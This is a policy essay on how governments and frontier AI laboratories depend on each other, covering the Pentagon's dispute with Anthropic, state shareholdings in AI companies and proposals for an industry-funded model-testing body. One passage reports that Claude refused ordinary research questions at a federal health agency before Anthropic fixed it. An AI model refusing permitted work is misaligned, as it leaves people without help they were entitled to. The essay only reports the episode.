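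Fewer people can inspect an AI model when it is used for secret work. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work. Anthropic cannot see what officials type into it, and cannot alter the model or switch it off once the government has installed it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version. A civilian testing body could examine the public Claude thoroughly and still learn little about how an intelligence agency uses the government version.

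The conflict of interest is greatest when the same agency both buys AI models and examines them. The National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, reportedly uses Mythos, and its director decides which models the June 2026 order covers.

An agency that buys from several laboratories can more easily do without any one of them. It is much less protected against a rule that binds all of them at once, as most proposed frontier safety regulations would.

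### What $200 million buys

In June 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI an agreement worth up to $200 million, and in July it awarded Anthropic, Google and xAI agreements with the same limit for each company. The government can spend much less than the limit. Anthropic's agreement was to run for two years.

These sums are tiny for such companies. Google's parent, Alphabet, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, so the full $200 million would have been less than 0.06% of that. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for computing from December 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. At that rate, its whole Pentagon agreement would cover about two days of computing. The company raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, roughly 400 times the agreement's ceiling.

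No laboratory of this size would give up its independence for $200 million. But the price is a poor measure of how much the state depends on the product. An army may pay very little for a mapping service and still rely on it to navigate.

A company can also lose far more than the contract's price. Anthropic told the California court that the government's full set of bans would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the contract's ceiling. Most of the danger came from Hegseth's announcement that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, because many large companies sell to the Pentagon. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to ask about the consequences, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic gave the revenue estimate while seeking an injunction, but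 the government did not rebut it.

Government work also gives companies standing that a newcomer would need a long time to match. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, then a high-level security authorisation for government cloud systems, then an agreement to offer Claude to all three branches of government. It is doubtful that such standing also protects a company from the state, because Anthropic had all of it in February 2026.

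### A contract clause and an ultimatum

Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, their terms of use allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations with it. The terms had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and relied on the government to keep its word. Before March 2026, nobody at the Pentagon had identified the company as a supply-chain risk.

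In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law did not address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

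On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered his department to include an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

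Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

At 3:47 pm the next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to do so. He accused the company of trying to "STRONG-ARM" the military into obeying its terms of service instead of the Constitution. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and the ban on contractors a little over an hour later. Within days, the Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies began cutting off Claude.

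Michael gave the official justification in a four-page memorandum on 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the risk had grown because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received it the next day. That same morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Michael is unlikely to have been finishing a contract with Anthropic if he truly feared sabotage.

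### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains vital AI during a war.

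| | California court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from a 2018 law on supply-chain security |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is hostile intent necessary? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | A permanent injunction against the designation and the wider bans | The exclusion from Pentagon contracts stands |

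Lin found that the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could tamper with a model already installed on military systems. The government still argued that the company might supply a sabotaged update. But it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, so its case rested on distrust of Anthropic. Lin ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for the company's speech, that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first, and that Hegseth had no authority to bar contractors from all dealings with the company. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

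At the D.C. Circuit hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that a government that distrusted the model could simply stop buying it. The government's lawyer replied that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines" and that the Pentagon had to act quickly, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

The appeals court sided with the government, holding that the 2018 law covers a supplier whose product might fail during an operation, whatever the supplier intends. The way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain the military even if the company did nothing further to the model, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority accepted that the Pentagon had skipped procedures the law requires before a designation, but called the error harmless. Judge Karen LeCraft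 Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law also required malicious intent.

Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority relied in part on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. This was apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic later fixed the problem. The court's use of these refusals as evidence of a security risk should worry anyone who wants safer models, because a safety tester might count such refusals in a model's favour.

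The two courts disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Anthropic's refusal of the contract term clearly mattered, since the company had talked about AI safety for years without losing its clearance. But an ordinary contract dispute does not explain a ban on all dealings between Anthropic and military contractors, which Hegseth announced on social media before his staff had written the justification. Lin's account fits the ban better. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the narrower exclusion, for which a contract dispute is a more believable reason.

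On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over all contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

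At the end of November, Anthropic had won against the wider bans but was still excluded from Pentagon contracts. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the company was "definitely" a supply-chain risk. He did not mention sabotage but complained that its terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development. These restrictions go beyond the two limits in the court record. He may have been describing Anthropic's standard terms for contractors, or exaggerating.

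### The companies that took the work

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in it were "safety theater". But OpenAI says its contracts prohibit using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On paper, these limits are very close to the ones over which Anthropic lost its Pentagon work.

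If OpenAI's limits are as strict as Anthropic's, the Pentagon can accept such limits, and its dispute with Anthropic was about something else, probably the public criticism. If they only repeat what the law already forbids, Amodei was right and the Pentagon gave up nothing. Which of these is true depends on the exact wording of the limits and on who decides whether a particular use violates them, and a company can hardly decide that if it cannot see how the military uses its model.

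The Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude, and did so during a war. In March it had given its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. By 11 September it had begun using frontier models adapted for the military and was ready to move all classified AI work to other suppliers by October (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). This counts against the claim that a state can never leave a supplier, and suggests that the difficulties of switching are real but temporary when good substitutes exist.

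The switch was also incomplete. In April, reports indicated that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos, and White House officials were discussing further cooperation on it with Amodei. Michael himself called Mythos a "separate national security moment" in May. The government found substitutes for Claude fairly easily but still wanted the one model that was unusually good at finding software flaws. This kind of dependence is more troubling for a safety regulator because the models hardest to replace are also likely to be among the most dangerous.

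### Fusion or domination?

The dispute counts against fusion because it suggests that the industry is still willing to object. Anthropic had an agreement worth up to $200 million, a Top Secret clearance and customers across the government, yet it refused, sued and won an injunction. The D.C. Circuit's docket lists briefs supporting Anthropic from trade associations such as TechNet, from employees of OpenAI and Google acting in their personal capacities, and from retired senior officers. The government had one supporting brief in that court, from the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank.

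State domination describes the case better. The government used a security power to punish a company for rejecting its terms, and a competitor promptly stepped in. The D.C. Circuit's ruling may make this easier to repeat. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the government might now use the 2018 law against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with its operational requirements. Every laboratory restricts its models in some way, and one with less money than Anthropic might quietly drop a safeguard to avoid the same treatment. Outsiders would then see only good relations between the company and the state.

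State domination could therefore come to resemble fusion, if laboratories stop objecting because they have seen the consequences. Nothing yet shows that this has happened. OpenAI publicly supports legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI, which a thoroughly intimidated company would probably avoid.

The government's side has a respectable argument. Joel Thayer of AFPI wrote that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Unlike a president, Amodei does not answer to voters. Even if Anthropic's two limits were wise, a private contract is a poor place to set a democracy's rules on domestic surveillance and lethal force.

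But this is an argument for legislation. If Congress prohibited mass surveillance by AI, "all lawful uses" would no longer include it, and no company would have to risk its business to forbid it. The Pentagon's demand had such wide consequences because little American law deals specifically with military AI.

In this dispute, Anthropic wanted to keep two limits that the government wanted removed. The fusion argument tends to overlook such cases; critics usually imagine a company that wants weaker safety rules and a government too dependent on it to insist on strong ones. An official who tried to impose the same limits by regulation would have had to overcome resistance from the Defense Department before any from Anthropic.

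### Where AI law stops

The EU AI Act is a general AI law, but Article 2(3) excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption applies to private contractors as well as armies.

The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If a company sells the same AI system to a hospital and an army, the system falls under the Act because it also has a civilian purpose, although the army's use remains exempt. A separate version built only for the army is outside the Act, but it comes under the Act if the police later use it for ordinary law enforcement.

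These rules give a laboratory a reason to build a separate military version, as Anthropic did in America with Claude Gov. The exemption refers to AI *systems*, while the Act places separate duties on providers of general-purpose *models*. A laboratory that offers its underlying model to the European public therefore still seems to have safety duties for that model, whatever it builds for an army. A model that only soldiers use would probably fall outside both sets of rules.

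Other rules have similar gaps. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI leaves out national defence and does not require governments to apply it to activities that protect national security. The White House's 2025 rules on how federal agencies use AI do not cover national security systems.

Governments can exempt military AI from regulation for reasons other than a partnership with the companies. Air forces generally certify their own aircraft, and few people would want a civilian inspector to publish the weaknesses of a missile defence system. The EU also had a legal reason, since its treaties leave national security to the member states. Military AI is still subject to the laws of war and, in America, to constitutional limits on searches.

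Exempting the military from AI regulation is more worrying when the military also insists on contracts that allow "any lawful use", because it is refusing the company's rules too. Its use of AI is then limited only by its own judgement and by older laws, written before anyone could search millions of messages at once. An inspector with a security clearance and no part in buying the models could provide some of the missing oversight without revealing secrets.

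National security also influences regulation beyond the formal exemptions. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri (2025) disputes the common belief that countries must give up safety oversight to win the AI race, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that abandoning safeguards would give a country only a brief lead, since by his figures the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He also shows that politicians and companies, including OpenAI and Google, appeal to competition to resist regulation. They would have reason to do so without military contracts, so his evidence does not show that the contracts caused the resistance. But a government that uses the same models for defence has one more reason to find the case against regulation convincing, and that case would also apply to the civilian versions,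 which no exemption covers.

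## State shareholdings and national champions

A government that uses a laboratory's models wants them to keep working. If it owned shares in the laboratory, it would also want the share price to rise, and a safety order can lower it even when no official uses the model. A government can develop a similar interest without owning shares if its ministers back a company as a "national champion" because they see it as the country's best hope in an important industry.

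### Intel's new shareholder

American proposals for AI companies mostly follow a deal with the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025, Intel agreed to sell the US government 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, for $8.9 billion. The government had already awarded Intel this money but not yet paid it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump seriously considering US equity stake in Nvidia, report says*.

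Intel described the stake as passive because the government got no board seat and no special right to information. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the Commerce Department holds the shares and must vote as the board recommends, except on a few matters, such as a proposal that would seriously harm Intel's relationship with the government. In the same filing, Intel warned that having a shareholder with so much power over the laws affecting it might deter other companies from doing deals with it.

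Only days earlier, Trump had called for the resignation of Intel's chief executive. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) quotes board papers, revealed by a shareholder lawsuit, in which a Commerce Department lawyer tells Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". According to the papers, the finance chief was also told that refusal would have consequences, and that the board should consider the benefits of "having a friend in this administration", including help with customers. The full notes of the meetings remain under seal, so the published extracts may be one-sided. But the threat and the offer of friendship came together, which suggests that state domination can lead to fusion.

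The government's stake has risen in value since the deal, reaching $36 billion by April 2026, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*. Trump later boasted that it had passed $60 billion, and advertising the company's share price to voters gives him a reason to protect it.

### Five per cent of OpenAI

Altman first suggested a government shareholding to Trump in early 2025, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*. In July 2026, the Financial Times reported a more definite plan. OpenAI would give 5% of its shares to a public fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil wealth, and Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta would give similar stakes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. The talks were at an early stage, and Anthropic was not holding talks of its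 own. A deal would probably need an act of Congress, because the government's purchase of Intel shares relied on a law about chips.

At the time, the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic called the offer a "political move" to gain favour, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*. Altman said he wanted the public to share in the profits from AI. The timing is some evidence for this, because he had first raised the idea more than a year before the government held up any of OpenAI's models.

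The government's stake would create a conflict of interest. Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, objected that the government "would be a shareholder and a regulator at the same time". She feared it would become less willing to impose or enforce safety rules that reduced the value of its investment.

The amount at stake is easy to estimate. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, according to Ziady (2026), in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*. A 5% holding would therefore be worth:

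5% × $852 billion = $42.6 billion

If a safety order cut the company's value by 10%, the state would lose:

10% × $42.6 billion ≈ $4.3 billion

This is slightly more than the $4 billion that led a tied regulator to accept three times as much risk in the earlier threshold model. By the autumn OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, and at that valuation the same order would cost the state $7 billion.

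It is less clear that a government would care about losing $4.3 billion, which is well under a thousandth of the roughly $7 trillion the United States spends each year. The 10% fall is an invented figure, and the state would lose money only if it sold its shares before the price recovered. The government also already has a larger interest in OpenAI through federal corporation tax, which takes 21% of a company's taxable profits once it makes any, and few people think that collecting tax makes a government unfit to regulate.

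State shareholdings differ from tax revenue in ways that matter more than the amount of money involved. The price of a listed share is public, and a fund that pays households would give voters a reason to follow it. Shares also tie the state's finances to particular companies. If a safety order against OpenAI led customers to switch to Anthropic, the Treasury could tax Anthropic's profits instead, but its OpenAI shares would still have lost value. The Treasury could even gain from restricting Anthropic if customers then moved to OpenAI.

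Altman's plan to include all the leading laboratories would reduce this favouritism, because the fund would often gain from one company what it lost on another. But a rule that slowed every laboratory at once could lower the value of the whole fund, so a government with equal stakes in all of them would probably be more reluctant to regulate the industry.

Shareholding could also make a bailout more likely. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* compares the risk with the 2008 financial crisis, when governments rescued banks they were too entangled with to let fail. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* that OpenAI's internal documents projected losses of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029. OpenAI's finance chief suggested government rescue funds in late 2025 but quickly withdrew the idea, and Altman said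 at the time that the government should not bail out companies.

### Half the shares, and votes to go with them

Under Senator Sanders's bill, every AI company with annual sales above $200 million would pay a one-time tax of half its stock, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The public fund that received the shares could not sell them or use its money for bailouts. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, estimates that the fund could initially pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year.

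Seven commissioners would run the fund. The president would nominate them from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The commissioners would use the fund's votes to block company decisions that hurt the public.

The best answer to Purser is that the commissioners could oppose a dangerous project from inside the company without having to prove that the project broke any law. The Commerce Department, by contrast, gains when Intel's share price rises but has almost no say in what Intel does.

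In practice, the commissioners' power would depend on the board seats that come with the shares, because shareholders do not normally vote on whether to release a product. The commissioners would also be responsible for the annual payments. If a $7 trillion fund fell by 10%, it would lose $700 billion, and an annual payout of 5% of the fund would shrink by about $100 a person. Delaying a model would then mean a smaller payment to every family in the country, which would create much stronger pressure than a 5% stake in one company.

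Sacks's warning about corporate-government fusion concerned control. He feared officials who decide what an AI may tell people, and a passive 5% stake would give them little power to do that. Purser's objection is about money, and a passive stake does nothing to meet it. A change that answers one of them can therefore make things worse for the other. The deals and proposals differ on both points:

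| Arrangement | The state's say in decisions | Does the state gain when the company's value rises? |
|---|---|---|
| Intel stake, 2025 | Almost none | Yes, on about 10% of the shares |
| US Steel "golden share", 2025 | A veto over some decisions | No |
| OpenAI's reported offer, 2026 | Undecided | Yes, on 5% |
| Sanders bill, 2026 | Half the votes, and board seats | Yes, on 50% |

The golden share gives the state a veto but no financial stake that would discourage its use. A similar share in an AI laboratory could let officials block a model release without the state losing money if the company's stock fell. This would not satisfy Sacks, because a president could use the veto against a company that had annoyed him.

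Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the talks with Anthropic, also opposes public ownership. Asked in September 2026 whether the government should take stakes in the big AI companies, he said "I hope not" and "We don't want government to get in the middle", according to BOL News. He would rather apply existing law after something goes wrong than regulate AI before release. His position avoids the conflict of interest Purser describes, but only because it leaves little regulation for the conflict to affect. It also fits poorly with his demand that Anthropic drop its limits on military use.

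### Turning the laboratories into public bodies

Some writers want the state to take over the laboratories altogether. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue for this on practical grounds in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). They argue that the companies may never make lasting profits, because frontier models are expensive to train, lose their value within months and face free competitors that are only slightly behind. If investors abandon the companies, Schneier and Sanders want the government to save the useful parts. National laboratories answering to Congress would develop the models, and regulated public utilities would run the data centres.

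Schneier and Sanders think public ownership would change the laboratories' goals. Without shareholders, the laboratories could publish more, use only properly licensed data, take no advertising money and stop repeating one another's enormous training runs. The last change matters for safety because laboratories that are not racing each other have less reason to release a model early. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI laboratories.

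The proposal depends on a market failure that had not happened by late 2026, as Anthropic's huge share sale in November showed. It also says little about who would regulate a public laboratory, or about a president who wanted to use the laboratory's models against opponents.

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) proposes using the Defense Production Act to seize AI companies without waiting for a crash or paying their owners. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs and treats control of it as a question of sovereignty. As evidence that the companies cannot set their own limits, he cites a draft bill that Anthropic supports. It would have regulators block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. He reads this as permission to harm up to 50 people,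 which seems unfair, since a threshold for banning a product does not make smaller harms lawful.

Ackerman's plan has a legal problem, because the US Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property. It also has a political problem, because Hegseth had already threatened to use the same act against Anthropic's limits on military use. Ackerman worries that AI companies are embedding themselves in the security state, yet a seizure under a defence law would give it direct control of their models.

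### When governments regulate governments

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) gives a reason to doubt that public ownership makes a company easier to control. It starts from the usual theory that a company obeys a rule when obeying costs less than the penalties it would otherwise expect. Obeying is often more expensive for a public body, because its managers have to persuade politicians to pay for new equipment. Penalties also deter it less, because a fine falls on the public that the regulator is meant to serve, and nobody can close a town's only water supply.

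Public bodies also have political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of official and court decisions over the environmental effects of its Tellico Dam, and Congress then exempted the dam from the law.

Konisky and Teodoro tested the theory by comparing public and private American facilities that do the same work. They studied power plants and hospitals under the Clean Air Act, and water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act. The public facilities broke the rules significantly more often, and regulators were less likely to penalise them for it. A policy brief by Teodoro and Konisky (2015) lists health violations and missed monitoring among the violations, and fines and formal enforcement among the penalties.

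The comparison cannot show that ownership caused the whole difference. Public hospitals and utilities often serve people whom private ones would turn away, so some may break rules because their job is harder. Konisky himself warned against simplistic conclusions, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015). Environmental inspectors also measure known pollutants against fixed limits, and frontier AI does not yet have comparable limits.

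The study applies more to Schneier and Sanders's public laboratories than to OpenAI's offer. A company that is 95% private can still lose customers and investors by breaking the law, and a regulator can fine it without taxpayers bearing most of the fine. But a city's waterworks belongs to a different government from the state or federal agency that inspects it. The inspectors had no shares to protect and were lenient anyway, so selling the shares would not prevent that kind of leniency. In 1977, as Konisky and Teodoro recall, the political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal concluded that large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation "may be incompatible".

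### Nvidia and the position in December 2026

By early December 2026, the federal government held stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute count cited in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Cato had estimated about 20 in June. None of the companies CBS News names is an AI laboratory. Trump had earlier told TIME "I might" when asked whether the government would invest in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

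Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Tad DeHaven of Cato expects them to investigate the existing stakes, which the administration acquired without congressional approval. Sanders would have to reintroduce his bill in the new Congress, and Trump could veto it.

Trump was also considering a stake in Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies rely on. Nvidia shows how far a government can go in backing a company without owning any of it. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down on 12 November over a scandal linked to alleged Chinese espionage. Trump campaigned for his return and, according to Mint's *Maybe I should do it*, said that keeping him in charge was imperative for America's lead over China in AI. Senior officials assured the board that Huang posed no security risk, and the board reinstated him 11 days after he stepped down.

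The same administration has to enforce the export rules that bar Nvidia from selling its best chips to China. Congress was examining whether Nvidia had failed to notice smuggling, and officials who had just vouched for Huang would find it awkward to conclude that he had been careless. Under a January 2026 rule, the government also receives a share of the proceeds when it lets Nvidia sell certain AI chips to China, which gives it a direct financial interest in approving those sales.

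### Mistral and the AI Act

The clearest European case of states backing national champions dates from 2023. In June, the European Parliament voted to amend the planned AI Act to impose duties on developers of foundation models, the large general models that other products run on. In November, with negotiations nearly over, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against binding rules for such models. They wanted the EU to regulate uses of AI and leave the models to codes of conduct, at first without penalties.

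France had a new company to protect in Mistral, which former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta had founded in Paris that spring. Many French politicians saw it as Europe's best answer to OpenAI. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly that the law should regulate products and not models. Germany had smaller hopes for its own company, Aleph Alpha. Italy had no laboratory of similar prominence, so protecting national champions cannot fully explain the joint paper. All three governments also feared that Europe would regulate AI before it had built an AI industry.

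Cédric O was France's minister for digital affairs until 2022, and then became an adviser to Mistral and one of its first shareholders. He warned that the Act could kill the company. In September 2023 the French government appointed him and Mensch to its committee on generative AI, so it was taking advice from a former minister who would gain personally if Mistral did well. But President Macron had wanted French technology champions for years, and he might have taken the same position without O.

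The three governments lost the main argument, because the agreement of December 2023 kept binding duties for the developers of general-purpose models. These developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations.

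France and its allies won some concessions. Developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply, open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation requirements, and smaller developers fall below the high threshold for the heaviest duties. Some of these provisions are sensible regardless of who asked for them. In February 2024, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million in it. The deal embarrassed politicians who had defended Mistral as a way to make Europe less dependent on American technology.

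France's support for Mistral weakened the Act but did not defeat it, largely because France could not decide alone. The European Parliament had its own position, and the Act needed its consent. If the French government had been writing a French law with a friendly majority in its own parliament, Mistral's supporters would probably have got more of what they wanted.

### The race with China

In the United States, politicians more often champion the whole industry than a single laboratory, usually citing competition with China. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, arguing that excessive state regulation would hold back American companies in a race with foreign adversaries. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. States with such laws could also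 lose some federal broadband money.

An executive order cannot repeal state laws, and Trump asked for proposals for a federal law that would override many of them. There is a reasonable case for a single national standard, since 50 different sets of rules are a nuisance even for a careful company. But Congress had not passed one when Trump signed the order. If the order had fully succeeded at that point, it would have removed rules without replacing them.

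Technology companies have used the same argument against antitrust law. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing, which a photographer captured, included a prepared reply that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2025, Google said that the remedies the Justice Department wanted in its search monopoly case would harm national security.

The argument for protecting national champions has a mixed record. Trump's first administration sued Google and Facebook in 2020, and his second still asked a court to make Google sell its Chrome browser. The judge refused to order the sale, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with Google's search engine. Officials continued to pursue antitrust cases against two of the country's most important technology companies while telling the public that the United States was in an AI race.

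The China argument may be more effective against safety rules than against antitrust cases. A prosecutor who has filed a suit must answer to a judge, and dropping the case attracts attention, but nobody has to explain why an agency never proposed a rule. Competition with China can also be a real public interest, which belongs in *L*. An independent regulator would ask how much a particular rule would reduce the lead over China, whereas a champion's supporters tend to treat any reduction as too much.

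### A regulator that does not own the shares

Governments can own part of a company and still leave its regulation to someone else. France, Germany and Spain own about a quarter of Airbus, but the EU's aviation safety agency certifies its aircraft. The American government owned no part of Boeing when the FAA misjudged the 737 MAX. Two manufacturers are limited evidence, but they suggest that ownership matters less than who inspects the product and how well they understand it.

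Under the AI Act, similarly, the European Commission's AI Office oversees the developers of general-purpose models, so the French government can promote Mistral but does not decide whether the company has met its duties under the Act. France can still put pressure on the Commission, which has its own industrial ambitions.

In the United States, the Commerce Department does nearly all of these jobs. It holds the Intel shares, its testing centre examines frontier models, and it cut off access to Anthropic's Fable 5 through what was probably an export control. The December 2025 order also made it responsible for identifying the state laws Trump wanted to remove. If a stake in OpenAI followed the Intel precedent, the department would own part of a company whose models it tests.

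## Oversight bodies funded by the companies

AI laboratories can fund their own oversight even when the government owns no shares in them, if it leaves the testing to a private body that they pay for. In the summer of 2026, Google and the head of its AI laboratory proposed such a body for frontier AI. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. Both ideas appeal to a state with little money and few experts.

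### How FINRA works

A self-regulatory organisation is a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry under the supervision of a government agency. Nearly everyone in this debate has in mind the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Its member firms fund it, and since 1983 Congress has generally required brokers to belong to such an organisation.

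According to Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, FINRA's board has 10 governors from the industry and 12 public governors, who cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm. FINRA's rules have the force of law for its members, and it inspects and punishes them. A firm can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and then to a federal court. The SEC must approve new rules and can "abrogate, add to, and delete from" existing ones, though it rarely edits them.

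FINRA's record is mixed. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, cites a former FINRA head of enforcement who said its fines were so low that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labelled none. The consulting firm SLCG counted at least 13 that deserved the label, but it advises firms that litigate over securities and may have an interest in a high count. These complaints do not show that a government agency would have done better.

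### The proposals of 2026

Mark Thomas, who has worked at the White House budget office, proposed a FINRA for frontier AI in April 2026. In June, Google adopted the structure in its policy framework and called it a "FARO". On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a similar plan in his own name.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a standards body funded by the industry, with independent technical experts on its board. The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough on them would count as a frontier model. Laboratories would share such models with the body for up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before a company could offer it in the United States. Hassabis wanted the body to start work "before year-end",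 according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

Three days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped prepare a government version, which the White House chief of staff was reviewing. The body would report to the SEC. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), which reprints the report, adds that it was unclear who would pay for the body or what tests it would run. Bloomberg's anonymous sources said the plan was meant to appease Wall Street and Silicon Valley by giving them a larger role in setting safety standards.

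These events fit the critics' description of dependent parties who quarrel and then settle. Weeks after the government restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI, officials were considering a plan to let the industry help write the rules, and Altman and Elon Musk had both praised Hassabis's version of it.

When the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones, David Sacks, who had warned against corporate-government fusion, said America was "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models. But he also thought Hassabis's idea had merit and preferred it to direct government regulation, according to Kahn. His objection seems to apply mainly to the second stage, when a model would need a pass before release. Hassabis's plan partly addresses this by making the tests compulsory only after they have been shown to work. Yoshua Bengio,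 a pioneer of deep learning, objected that the plan needed a clear timetable for becoming mandatory.

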